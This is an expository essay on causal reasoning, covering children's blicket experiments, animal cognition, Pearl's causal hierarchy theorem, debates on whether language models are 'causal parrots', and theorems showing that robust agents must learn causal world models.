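A puppet experiment is harder to explain by association. Sixteen four-year-olds saw two puppets, X and Y, move together several times, and knew that one of them made the other move. Then the experimenter visibly pulled Y's stick, and X stayed still. If Y made X move, X should have moved too, so X must be the cause, and the children chose X 78% of the time. Other four-year-olds saw the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead, which gave no evidence about the cause, and they chose X only 31% of the time. The sample was small, but an association rule needs the candidate cause to be specified beforehand, and nothing here specified it. The children had to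 treat Y's moving and someone's moving Y as different kinds of evidence, which is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing.

### A rule that adults miss

The children in these experiments worked out which blocks were causes. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, asked whether children could also learn what kind of rule a machine follows. Some machines need only one blicket to turn on, while others need two at once, as a microwave needs both power and a press of the button.

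Their second experiment compared 74 children, most of them four or five, with 82 undergraduates. Some of each group first saw examples of a machine that needed two blickets, others saw one that needed only one, and the rest saw no examples. Then everybody saw the same puzzle with new blocks:

- D alone fails, three times.
- E alone fails.
- D and F together work, then D, E and F together, then D and F again.

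If one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, F is a blicket and D isn't. If the machine needs two, D and F are probably both blickets, and D's three failures to turn it on alone aren't evidence against it. After seeing examples of a machine that needed two, 92% of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When Lucas and colleagues asked participants which blocks they would use to turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose more than one, whereas 18 of 28 adults chose just one. After the one-blicket examples, children and adults largely agreed.

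Lucas and colleagues think adults have learned from experience to expect that a single cause is enough, so they need more evidence to abandon that expectation. It helps in familiar situations, where Lucas and colleagues accept that adults learn better. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) adds a second possible reason, that young brains may be inherently more flexible and exploratory but less efficient. Most experiments of this kind involve children from Western, educated families, but Gopnik (2017), in *When children are better learners than adults are*, reported the same pattern among children in Peru and in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poorer families, in Oakland.

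This result is awkward for anyone who wants to rank minds by how fast they learn new causes. The undergraduates were far ahead of the preschoolers by most measures of intelligence, but they did worse here because of knowledge that usually helps them.

### Children as experimenters

In the experiments so far, an adult had chosen all the evidence. Gopnik's view also requires children to look for evidence themselves. Earlier research was discouraging, since even older children and untrained adults tend to change several things at once when asked to design an experiment.

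In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) observed what 64 preschoolers, with an average age of four years and nine months, did without being asked to experiment. They used a red box with two levers that made a toy duck and a puppet pop out of the top. With 16 of the children, the experimenter always pressed one lever while the child pressed the other, so the duck and puppet appeared together and the child couldn't tell which lever controlled which toy. The other 48 children, in three groups, also saw each lever work by itself. Each child then had a minute alone with the red box and a new yellow one.

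Children normally prefer a new toy to a familiar one. Of the three groups that knew how the levers on the old red box worked, two spent longer with the new toy and the third divided its time about equally between the two toys. But children who had seen only ambiguous evidence about the levers spent longer with the old box, and 12 of those 16 pressed each lever separately at some point, which was enough to show what each one did.

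The preference for the red box is the stronger finding, because all four groups had seen about the same amount of it. The 12 out of 16 result is weaker evidence, since a child who plays with a two-lever box for half a minute may well press each lever on its own without wanting to find anything out. Schulz and Bonawitz also point out that they didn't test whether the children learned from their play, and that many of the children were visitors to a science museum.

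In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues gave 85 children aged four and five an on-screen blicket detector and three objects, and let them play for as long as they liked. On average, the children made the machine light up within 25 seconds but kept playing for about three minutes in all. Among children who had first seen one machine that needed two blickets and another that needed one, 71% tried enough combinations to work out in principle how the new machine worked and which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of children whose examples had left the possible rules unclear.

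Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with two programs that knew in advance that there were eleven possibilities and picked the most informative tests. The programs were idealized calculations rather than trained AI agents. Each test has two outcomes, so separating eleven equally likely possibilities takes at least 3.5 tests on average, and the better program needed 3.55. The children ran about 12 tests each but often didn't gather enough evidence, whereas the programs always did.

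On the measure that Kosoy and colleagues chose, the programs did better than the children. But the children were apparently considering more than the eleven possibilities on the programs' list. About two-thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and about one in six tested the machine with nothing on it. Some repeated a combination, perhaps to see whether the machine was reliable. These tests don't help if the programs' list is right, but they make sense for someone who doesn't know that it is. Kosoy and colleagues prefer this explanation to the simpler one that children are inefficient, though it rests largely on their interpretation of individual children's moves.

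### Passing on and finding out

Gopnik's group has turned this research into an argument about AI. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) hold that language models are "cultural technologies", which help people pass on what other people know, rather than intelligent agents. The journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguishes reproducing faithfully what people have said or done from finding out what is true, which requires a learner to check beliefs against the world and drop the ones that fail. If every book in a library contains the false claim that a herb cures fevers, a perfect transmitter will repeat it. Discovering the error requires giving the herb to some patients and not to others, then comparing the results.

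Yiu and colleagues tested the idea by comparing how well models and children could discover new tools and new causal structures. Yiu concluded in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that models can summarize conventional wisdom but "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on" it as a child can. Gopnik and three co-authors kept the label in a 2025 *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*.

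The distinction is useful, but it separates ways of learning, so the verdict on an AI system depends on how that system learns. The models of 2023 learned mostly from what people had written and drawn. Since then, language models have become agents that run a program and try something else if it fails, and developers train them on the results of such attempts. These agents check their attempts against the world, at least within a computer. Children also rely on transmission, since most of what they know about germs or planets comes from other people.

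### How far animals get

If causal learning sets children apart from machines, it should matter whether it also sets them apart from animals. One of the 2017 commentaries on Lake and colleagues' article objected that most of the ingredients of human thinking it lists are also found in animal thinking. Birds build nests of a kind they have never seen built, and apes can tell when a branch is too weak to hold them. Such animals must have something like a model of the causes that matter to them.

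Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, agree that animals have parts of the ability and try to say which parts. In their account causal knowledge varies in how general it is and in how closely it depends on the learner's own actions. The second scale has three steps:

1. *First-personal*: if I shake the branch, the fruit will fall.
2. *Third-personal*: if she shakes the branch, the fruit will fall, so I could do the same.
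3. *Impersonal*: if the wind shakes the branch, the fruit will fall.

Babies reach the first step by about three months. If an experimenter ties a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, the baby quickly learns to kick, but has to learn again when the ribbon moves to the other foot. By nine months, infants copy a new action to get its effect. At 14 months, infants who see an adult switch on a light box with her forehead use their own foreheads, unless her hands were busy holding a blanket, in which case they use their hands. Goddu and Gopnik place the full third step, which includes imagining interventions that nobody could carry out, after the age of four and only in humans.

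On this account, a dog that expects its owner when it hears a key in the door has learned an association. A dog that barks to get someone to open the door has first-personal causal knowledge, because it is changing one thing to change another. DQN also had first-personal causal knowledge of Atari games.

Most animals seem to stop at about that point. Even crows and chimpanzees have trouble learning a cause from events other than their own deliberate actions. In one experiment, someone waved two sticks in front of chimpanzees to show that one was rigid and the other floppy. The chimpanzees often chose the floppy one to rake in a reward and kept trying with it.

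Some other animals may also reason about causes. Apes that see a trail of yogurt drips infer that it leads to yogurt, but not if the drips were there before anyone hid the yogurt. Several experiments suggest that rats can learn a causal structure by watching and then use it to act effectively. If those results hold up, rats do something close to what Gopnik and colleagues thought in 2004 that only children had shown. Goddu and Gopnik still call the evidence for fully human-like causal understanding in animals very limited.

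Many of the disputes are about whether an animal understands a cause or has only learned a pattern. Some animals look for food under a slanting board, and they may know that the food makes it slant or only that slanting boards and food go together. The same question applies to human infants. At four months they look longer when a dropped object turns up underneath a shelf, as if they knew it couldn't have got through, yet two-year-olds who see the same thing search under the shelf. Correct predictions alone don't settle whether a creature has causal knowledge it can act on, and there is no reason to hold machines to a different standard.

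Crows and chimpanzees are intelligent by any reasonable standard. If they lack impersonal causal understanding, then it isn't necessary for intelligence in general, though it may well be necessary for human intelligence. The only causal ability that might still be necessary would then be the first step, knowing what one's own actions do, and quite simple learning programs already have it.

### From children to machines

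Children learn causes by acting and revising their beliefs, which shows that this way of learning works. It doesn't show that a machine has to learn the same way, and some of the research suggests otherwise. Gopnik and colleagues describe what children compute but leave the mechanism open, so a neural network that gave the same answers to the same evidence would fit their theory as well as a child does. The programs in Kosoy and colleagues' study identified blickets more efficiently than any preschooler, without going through a child's development.

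Those programs didn't have to think of the eleven possibilities, because the researchers had listed them. Children come up with their own. How a learner searches through all the causal hypotheses it might consider is still an open problem, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Children show that a solution exists, which seems to be the best reason for AI researchers to study them. But the blicket experiments mostly measure how children choose among a few hypotheses, so we learn much less from them about where the hypotheses come from.

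Children also want to know how things work. Kosoy and colleagues note that an agent rewarded only for lighting up the detector would learn to pile all the blocks on every time, which always works but doesn't show which ones are blickets. To learn causes, a machine needs some incentive beyond lighting the detector, though it needn't be a child's curiosity.

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, explain human causal thinking as an adaptation to the way people live. People can act on their surroundings, but some actions take a lot of effort or carry risks. They can attend to only a few things at a time, and they constantly deal with other people and with objects that people designed. Thinking in terms of a few simple causes helps them in these conditions, whereas many other organisms thrive with hardly any internal model. Lange and Kording conclude that machines working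 in similar conditions would benefit from thinking this way, which is a weaker claim than saying every intelligent machine must.

Like Dominitz and Manski, proponents of this argument hold that more observational data won't get a learner past hidden confounders. The results of interventions can get both children and machines past them, even if they don't intervene themselves. A toddler who sees an adult light up a box by touching it with her forehead learns from someone else's experiment, and a machine might do the same by reading a clinical trial report.

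## The argument that association alone cannot answer causal questions

Pearl's best-known argument about AI concerns machines that learn only from observational data, with no results from experiments, their own or anyone else's. In 2018 he wrote that almost all learning machines of the day were limited in this way, and he concluded that human-level AI could not come from such machines alone.

### Pearl's case

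*The Book of Why*, which Pearl published the same year with the writer Dana Mackenzie, uses the example of a rooster that crows before sunrise. A program with a record of ten thousand mornings can predict the sunrise from the crowing almost perfectly. But if the rooster crowed every morning, the record doesn't show whether silencing it would stop the sun from rising. Recording more mornings wouldn't help, because they would contain the same pattern.

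Many researchers thought deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had moved beyond this sort of curve-fitting. Some pointed out that training is also designed to avoid fitting accidents of the sample. Pearl answered that a system stays at the level of association whatever objective it optimizes, as long as that objective depends only on its observations. Two different causal set-ups can produce exactly the same observations, so the system must give the same answer for both, and if the right answers differ, it is wrong about at least one.

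Pearl also wrote that Babylonian astronomers made more accurate forecasts than the Greeks, who imagined the stars as fire showing through small holes. Yet a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the size of the earth, an experiment that Pearl thinks would never have occurred to a "Babylonian curve-fitter". The story illustrates well what models are for, but it is weaker as evidence about learning machines because it does not show whether a machine could form its own model from observations. Pearl's conclusion covers only "model-blind" machines, and he lists methods that can narrow down the possible causal graphs from observations, given some mild assumptions.

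### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all structural causal models, none of the three levels collapses into the one below it. A level collapses if every model that agrees with the correct model about everything at the level below, such as every probability an observer could estimate, also agrees with it at the higher level. Data from the lower level would then settle every question at the higher one.

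Associations alone never determine the effects of interventions. Where variables are associated, the proof builds a rival model in which one hidden variable determines all the others. For example, each patient in a hospital's records could have been dealt a card at random from a large deck, with the treatment, severity and outcome already printed on it. With the right proportions of cards, such a deck can reproduce any records exactly. But nothing on a card affects anything else on it, so changing a patient's treatment never changes the outcome. To conclude from records that a treatment works, one therefore needs a reason from outside the records to reject this model.

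In a few exceptional cases, experiments are enough to answer counterfactual questions. If a coin flip sets a switch and a lamp always copies the switch, experiments rule out every rival model, so they also settle whether the lamp would have been off had the switch been off. A model drawn at random has zero probability of being such a case, just as a random point on a ruler has zero probability of falling exactly on the 12-centimetre mark. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses a topological definition of rarity and also finds that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a negligible set of models.

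Experiments can fail to settle a counterfactual, as an example with a fair coin shows. Let X be 1 if a patient gets a drug and Y be 1 if she survives. U is a hidden coin flip that stands for something in her constitution, and a separate coin flip decides who gets the drug. With an *inert* drug, Y = U. With a *double-edged* drug, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

| Hidden coin U | Drug given? X | Y, inert drug | Y, double-edged drug |
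|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose half of all patients survive without treatment. An inert drug leaves that rate unchanged, and so does a drug that saves the half who would have died and kills the half who would have survived. A trial of either drug would therefore find about 50% survival in both the treated and untreated groups, however large the trial.

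Suppose an untreated patient died, so X = 0 and Y = 0. In both models, U must then be 0. If the drug is inert, she would have died with it too. If it is double-edged, she would have lived with it, because X and U would have differed. A court judging the doctor who withheld the drug would want to know which model is correct, but no trial of the drug could show this.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an invented case in which each level leads to different advice. Patients choose between a human doctor and an AI one. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive the year, against 80% of those who choose the human, so the records favour the AI. If everyone had to see the AI, 89% would survive, and if everyone had to see the human, 94% would, so a randomized trial favours the human. But patients who prefer the AI would do better with the human (98% survival instead of 90%), and those who prefer the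 human would do better with the AI (85% instead of 80%). The best policy is to send each patient to the doctor they wouldn't have chosen, and by these figures 95% would then survive. An ordinary trial would miss this, but one that recorded each patient's preference before assigning a doctor would find it.

The theorem concerns exact answers, but an approximate answer is sometimes enough. If 99% of patients survive with a drug and 1% without it, the probability that the drug made the difference for a treated survivor lies between about 99% and 100%. Models can still differ within that range, but the difference would matter to hardly anyone. The theorem's "almost all" also describes how abundant models are mathematically, not how often people encounter them. Exceptions can be common in practice because engineers deliberately build them, as when they design a lamp to match its switch.

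### Causal parrots

By 2023 language models were answering some causal questions correctly, although the theorem seems to imply that making them bigger will never make them better at such questions. Pearl had dismissed these models on social media as "castles in the air". Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) largely agreed with him in *Causal Parrots* and tried to explain the correct answers.

Some researchers have found what they call a loophole in the theorem, which is that observations can include causal conclusions other people have already reached. Someone with altitude and temperature readings from many mountains has to infer that altitude affects temperature, while someone with an encyclopedia can read it there.

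"Causal Parrots" defines a structural model as *meta* relative to another when observations from it answer questions about interventions in the other. In the paper's example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because rich countries have more of both. Data on chocolate and prizes alone can't establish that explanation. Suppose another variable, W, has as its value a drawing of the causal graph, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes and none between chocolate and prizes. Anyone who observes W can see that sending a country more chocolate won't increase its number of laureates. In a language model's training text, encyclopedias and textbooks serve the same purpose as W.

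Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever language models answer causal questions correctly, they do so by learning correlations in text. The statement "altitude causes temperature" and the question "Does altitude cause temperature?" are correlated in text because both were written in a world where altitude does affect temperature. A model that learns this correlation can recite causal facts without having a causal model. Zečević and colleagues call such a system a "causal parrot", adapting "stochastic parrots", a label for language models that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021.

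"Causal Parrots" acknowledges that it does not prove its conjecture that language models answer causal questions by reciting causal facts from their training text. A proof would have to identify the process that put those facts into the text and show that reciting them is the best answer by the standard of the training. The paper considers both steps more or less infeasible. It also tests whether models give the causal facts when asked, and it calls them "weak" parrots because the results were uneven and a good parrot would have recited more of the facts.

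One of their own tests is evidence against the conjecture. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. No training text reports what quabs cause, so GPT-4 can't have recalled the answers. It may have learned from text the general pattern that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, but applying that pattern correctly to new things is more than reciting. However, six questions is a small sample, and following causes given in the question is much easier than finding them.

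At one point, "Causal Parrots" counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact, wherever the fact came from. By that standard, a language model is causal about everything it recites correctly. The paper's conclusion that language models "cannot be causal" therefore needs a stricter standard, understanding, which the paper associates with learning from physical measurements. But very few people have measured for themselves that it gets colder at higher altitudes, and the paper remarks that people mostly just recall it.

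*Causal Cartographer* (2025) still takes this view. It starts from the premise that language models have shown no causal reasoning beyond memorized relationships, and it proposes to remedy this by making a language model reason within an explicit network of causes.

### From the theorem to a verdict on machines

In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, the philosophers Wu and Yu argue that models like GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that structural causal models are still valuable and giving machines a causal inference engine is still a good idea. Pearl's criticism is distinct from the theorem, which no machine could refute. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result.

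The theorem limits what data determine, whoever or whatever analyses them. Epidemiologists who had the hospital's records but knew nothing about diseases or doctors would be no more able to answer causal questions than a neural network. So the theorem can't by itself show that people have an ability that machines lack. People answer causal questions by running experiments, reading about other people's, or making assumptions, and the case against machines depends on whether machines can do the same.

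If a language model's observations are sentences, the causal hierarchy theorem limits what it can infer about the effects of changing those sentences, but the sentences can still be informative about the world. Pearl came to accept this. When Mackenzie interviewed him for Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine, he said that the restrictions of his ladder of causation "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that text may contain information from the levels of intervention and counterfactuals. Strictly, the theorem still holds, but its condition that the data come only from a lower level is not met. A trial report, for example, contains the results of an intervention. A paper on how a drug works can also contain information that no trial could provide. A trial can't distinguish a drug that does nothing from one that saves as many patients as it kills,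 because the death rates are the same. If a paper described an enzyme that turns the drug into a poison in half of all people, a reader could tell the two apart.

Text also contains false causal claims, such as that a certain herb cures fevers, so a reader needs some way to decide which claims to believe. A language model that trusts a trial report over a rumour relies on an assumption about how text relates to the world, and text alone can't fully justify that assumption. Part of Pearl's argument therefore still applies to systems that learn from text, and it applies equally to a person who only reads.

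In November 2026, the quote-of-the-day column on the technology site TechRadar featured Pearl's line that deep learning has given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The line comes from *The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote before he changed his mind about text.

Machines can also learn by acting, as DQN did when it learned Atari games from the rewards its own actions brought. Bareinboim and colleagues list this method, reinforcement learning, under intervention. Pearl rated it lower in the 2023 interview, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*. He put it at "level one and three-fourths". After many games of chess, he said, a system can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can't infer anything about a third move that it hasn't tried. It also can't infer the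 effect of combining interventions. Two medicines may each be safe alone but deadly together, and separate trials wouldn't show it.

This is true of a system that only stores how well each action has worked, but not of a chess program that has the rules. The rules are in effect a causal model of the board, so the program can judge an untried move by playing it out. A language model that can use tools may also try the third option. Changing one line of a program and running it again, for example, is an intervention.

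A machine can also re-run a computer program with the same random numbers and a single value changed. In the coin example, this would mean seeing the same patient, with the same U, both with and without the drug, which would show whether the drug does nothing or helps some patients and harms others. A machine is no more able than a doctor to do this with real patients.

Even a machine that never acts can also draw causal conclusions from associations if it adds assumptions. Rain and a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated in general but related on mornings when the grass is wet. If we assume that influences don't cancel out exactly and that there are no hidden common causes, we can infer from this pattern that rain and the sprinkler affect the grass and not the other way round.

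Stronger assumptions yield numbers. Suppose we want to know how much smoking raises the risk of cancer, and we suspect a gene, which nobody has measured, of making people both smoke and fall ill. The back-door formula is no use, because it would require data on the gene. But assume that smoking (X) affects cancer (Y) only through tar in the lungs (Z), and that the gene affects tar only by way of smoking. Then the *front-door* formula gives the answer:

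P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Z = z | X) × Σ_x′ P(Y | Z = z, X = x′) × P(X = x′)

The formula works out how smoking changes tar, then how tar changes cancer, and joins the two. Suppose half of all people smoke, and 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. These invented figures give the share who get cancer:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 12% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 4% |

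Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the cancer risk is 16% with tar and 8% without. The effect of smoking can then be calculated without running an experiment or measuring the gene. If everybody smoked, 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 8% = 15.2% would get cancer, and if nobody did, 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 8% = 8.8% would. The raw rates are 19.2% for smokers and 4.8% for non-smokers, so smoking accounts for less than half of the difference.

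As with the back-door formula, the answer is only as reliable as the assumptions. The theorem doesn't settle whether a machine could learn good enough assumptions from its training, without engineers writing them in. Some researchers argue that any agent that copes well with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned them.

### Observations from an invented world

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) studied what language models learn from observations of an invented world that no other text describes. The researchers generated a causal graph in which every variable is either true or false and follows a logical rule. For example, a bell rings only if a lamp is lit and a door is shut. They turned observations from this world into text and fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on it, rather than describing the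 world in the question, because language models acquire most of their knowledge in training. They then tested the models on simple predictions, questions about associations and questions about interventions.

The models learned individual mechanisms and coped with changed conditions if their training had included some examples from those conditions. But they had trouble combining mechanisms into chains they hadn't seen, dealing with new kinds of scenario, and applying what they had learned to related tasks. The researchers conclude that the models absorb local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world.

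The models' failure to join causal links into a chain is better evidence for the parrot view than the theorem is. Observations alone can leave questions about interventions open, so a wrong answer to one might be excusable. Failing to join a chain is harder to excuse, because the training had supplied the links. Anyone who knows that lighting a lamp makes a bell ring, and that the bell makes a dog bark, can work out that lighting the lamp will make the dog bark.

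GPT-4, however, had no trouble with quabs and blaongs when the links were in the question. The difficulty may therefore lie less in causal reasoning than in combining facts that a model has stored during training. That would be a serious weakness, because a causal model is useful largely for combining what one already knows. But the weakness would come from a particular way of learning, and other kinds of training might reduce it. For instance, a model could train on a simulator that shows what happens when one value changes and everything else stays the same, so it wouldn't be limited to observations.

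## The argument that causal knowledge comes with general competence

Some researchers see no need to ask separately whether a machine reasons about causes. They judge intelligence by how well a system does on many different tasks, and they expect it to acquire causal models wherever the tasks require them. To them, it hardly matters whether this causal knowledge comes from text, a simulator or an engineer, as long as the system does the tasks well.

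### Intelligence as performance

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, belongs to this tradition. They also turned it into a formula that gives each agent π (a rule for choosing actions) a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simple environments count for more. One that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. No program can compute K for every environment, so practical tests can only approximate the score.

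Causes don't appear in the formula, but an agent that mistakes a sign for a cause will often act on the wrong thing. For example, a farmer who noticed that open umbrellas go with rain, and opened umbrellas to water the crops, would get little reward. But because only rewards count, two agents that earn the same rewards get the same score whatever is inside them, even if one of them is Ned Block's giant look-up table.

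### Learned models instead of built-in ones

Ten years later, Legg was one of 19 DeepMind researchers who commented on Lake and colleagues' article. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), they accepted the list of ingredients, including causality, and agreed that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models. They wanted to add autonomy, meaning that machines should build their own models and learn how to use them, with as little hand-engineering as possible.

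Botvinick and colleagues worried mainly that building models by hand would not scale. Engineers can write down models of physics and of other minds because mature sciences exist for both. They doubted that anyone could do the same for human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing the Atari game Frostbite draws on a great deal of knowledge about igloos, cold water and polar bears.

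Botvinick and colleagues also questioned whether Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the program that learns a character from one example, had really needed so little practice. Its designers had drawn on their own long experience when they put in the idea of strokes, and Botvinick's group compared this to the "pretraining" that Lake and colleagues criticized in neural networks. A neural network built by Danilo Rezende and others at DeepMind could draw plausible new versions of an Omniglot character after seeing it once, and the same design worked on photographs of faces, where BPL's strokes are no help.

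DeepMind's researchers accepted some built-in assumptions. Image-recognition networks had long been built on the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. A newer network was built on the assumption that the world consists of objects that affect one another, and it learned the behavior of physical systems well enough to handle numbers of objects it had never seen. These assumptions are general enough that the networks still learn the details of each subject.

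Botvinick and colleagues also thought that a model is valuable because it helps an agent act well, not because it is true. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for most everyday purposes but not for particle physics. Agents should therefore have models only as accurate as their likely tasks require, since more accurate ones take too much effort to acquire and use. Having a causal model is then a matter of degree. An agent might know exactly what a brake pedal does and nothing about brake fluid, and on this view its model would be adequate until it had to repair a car.

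Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues disagreed more deeply with Lake and colleagues in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, a commentary on the same article. They didn't accept that people's knowledge has to consist of explicit parts and rules. They thought recent advances in computer vision and translation had been possible because engineers gave up such representations, which cope badly with subtle effects of context. They also asked where people's "start-up software" comes from, since evolution might have supplied some intuitive physics but can hardly have supplied a model of alphabets, a recent human invention.

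Hansen and colleagues proposed instead that networks accumulate experience. They conceded that most networks of the day didn't. For example, the one that learned Atari games started from nothing with each game. A person learning chess, by contrast, also learns to predict the opponent's moves and explain positions, and gets comments from a teacher. Each of these tasks constrains what the learner can believe about the others. They cited a translation network that, after training on several pairs of languages, could translate between pairs it had never practised. They suggested training networks on tasks common in human culture, such as following written instructions, taking in a teacher's comments or explaining one's behaviour convincingly.

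### The 2017 forecast, seen from 2026

In their reply, Lake and colleagues thought it unlikely that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality would emerge from a generic network. They did not list causality, although their article had called it one of the ingredients. The omission may mean little, because they regard intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as causal models. But a network that acquired causal knowledge of medicine or car engines would not, strictly speaking, have contradicted them.

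As a forecast about engineering, the sentence has not held up well. The most capable systems of late 2026 are large networks of fairly generic design, without a built-in physics engine or theory of other minds. They learned to talk sensibly about dropped glasses and hurt feelings mostly from text. Developers also train them to follow instructions and take in corrections, much as Hansen and colleagues had proposed. GPT-4's success with quabs and blaongs was a small example of combining familiar parts in a new way.

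The forecast can be defended in two ways. First, although the networks are generic, they learned from text written by people who already had intuitive physics and psychology, whereas Lake and colleagues were mostly discussing networks that learned from pixels and scores. Second, the forecast includes the word "genuine", so one can accept that a machine gives the right answers and still deny that it has the real thing. It is difficult to settle whether it does by listing successes, so it helps to know whether good performance of some kind would *guarantee* causal knowledge.

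### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent must learn a causal model to cope with new conditions.

Their agent observes some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the surroundings. Then somebody changes the surroundings by intervening on one or more variables, for instance by fixing a value, raising it by a set amount or turning every yes into a no. The intervention may also be chosen by lottery from several of this kind. The agent knows the intervention or the lottery, but gets no chance to practise. Its *regret* is the average payoff of the best possible decision rule minus the average payoff of its own.

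If the agent's regret is zero under every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff. If the regret is small, its decisions yield an approximate model whose errors shrink in proportion to the regret, though the model may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under all these changes.

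The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent copes with interventions on *every* variable in its surroundings.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that the payoff depends on. Forecasting the weather fits this condition, and steering a car doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would survive without it.
- No single decision is best whatever the surroundings are like. Otherwise the agent could always make that decision and know nothing.
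- The set of variables includes all common causes, though the agent needn't be able to observe them.
- The person who reconstructs the model knows the payoffs.

Like the hierarchy theorem, the result holds for "almost all" cases. It can fail, for example, when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but leaves its average exactly the same.

### Reading a causal model off a series of bets

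In a simple version of the proof, an agent bets each morning on whether a cellar floor is wet (Y = 1) or dry (Y = 0), and wins one point if it is right. The cellar has a pump, which is either on (X = 1) or off (X = 0). We want to find out from the bets alone how likely the floor is to be wet if somebody switches the pump on.

We tell the agent about a lottery. With probability q, somebody switches the pump on and leaves the floor alone. Otherwise somebody hoses the floor, which makes it wet for certain. The agent knows q but not which of the two things has happened. If q is close to 0, the best bet is "wet". Suppose that at q = 1, where the pump is certain to be on, the agent bets "dry". Then its best bet must switch somewhere in between, and at that point a wet floor and a dry floor are equally likely:

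q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1/2

Rearranging gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 − 1/(2q)

If the bet switches at q = 0.625, the probability is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2.

We can do the same with the pump off. If the agent now bets "wet" at q = 1, the other branch of the lottery must make the floor dry, so somebody mops it, and the equation becomes q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 1/2. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the probability of a wet floor is 0.8. So turning the pump on lowers the chance of a wet floor from 80% to 20%, a causal fact we inferred only from the agent's bets on "wet" or "dry".

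An agent that confused seeing the pump run with somebody switching it on would lose points. Suppose a rain sensor normally controls the pump, and in the records the floor was wet on 60% of the days when the pump ran. An agent that relied on this figure would bet "wet" at every value of q. When somebody was certain to switch the pump on, it would win 20% of the time, although it could have won 80% by betting "dry". An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch its bet anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so we can conclude only that the probability of a wet floor when somebody switches the pump on is between about 16% and 24%.

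Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. The reconstructed models became less accurate as the allowed regret increased.

One could object that the theorem's conclusion is already contained in its assumptions, since an agent that copes with every intervention obviously knows what interventions do. The objection has some force, but it is less obvious that decisions about a single payoff are enough to identify the causal relations among all the variables that influence it, including variables the agent never observes. A doctor who could treat patients well on any ward, whatever drugs they had already had, would have to know how those drugs affect diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

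The result supports both Pearl's claim that causal knowledge is necessary, at least for robust decisions, and the performance view that a capable enough agent will have it. But it doesn't show that an agent can become that capable. To do so, the agent needs the right causal model, which it can't identify if its training data fit several, and the causal hierarchy theorem implies that purely observational data usually do. The reconstructed model also covers only interventions, so it may not answer counterfactual questions.

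### Agents that pursue goals

The theorem does not cover agents whose actions change the world, which are the kind most people have in mind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covered them with a different proof. The paper was partly a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

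Here a world model is a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent does a. The agent accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one", and n is the greatest number of steps in such a goal. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can watch which action the agent picks for each goal can then estimate every probability P in the table, with an error of at most

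√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

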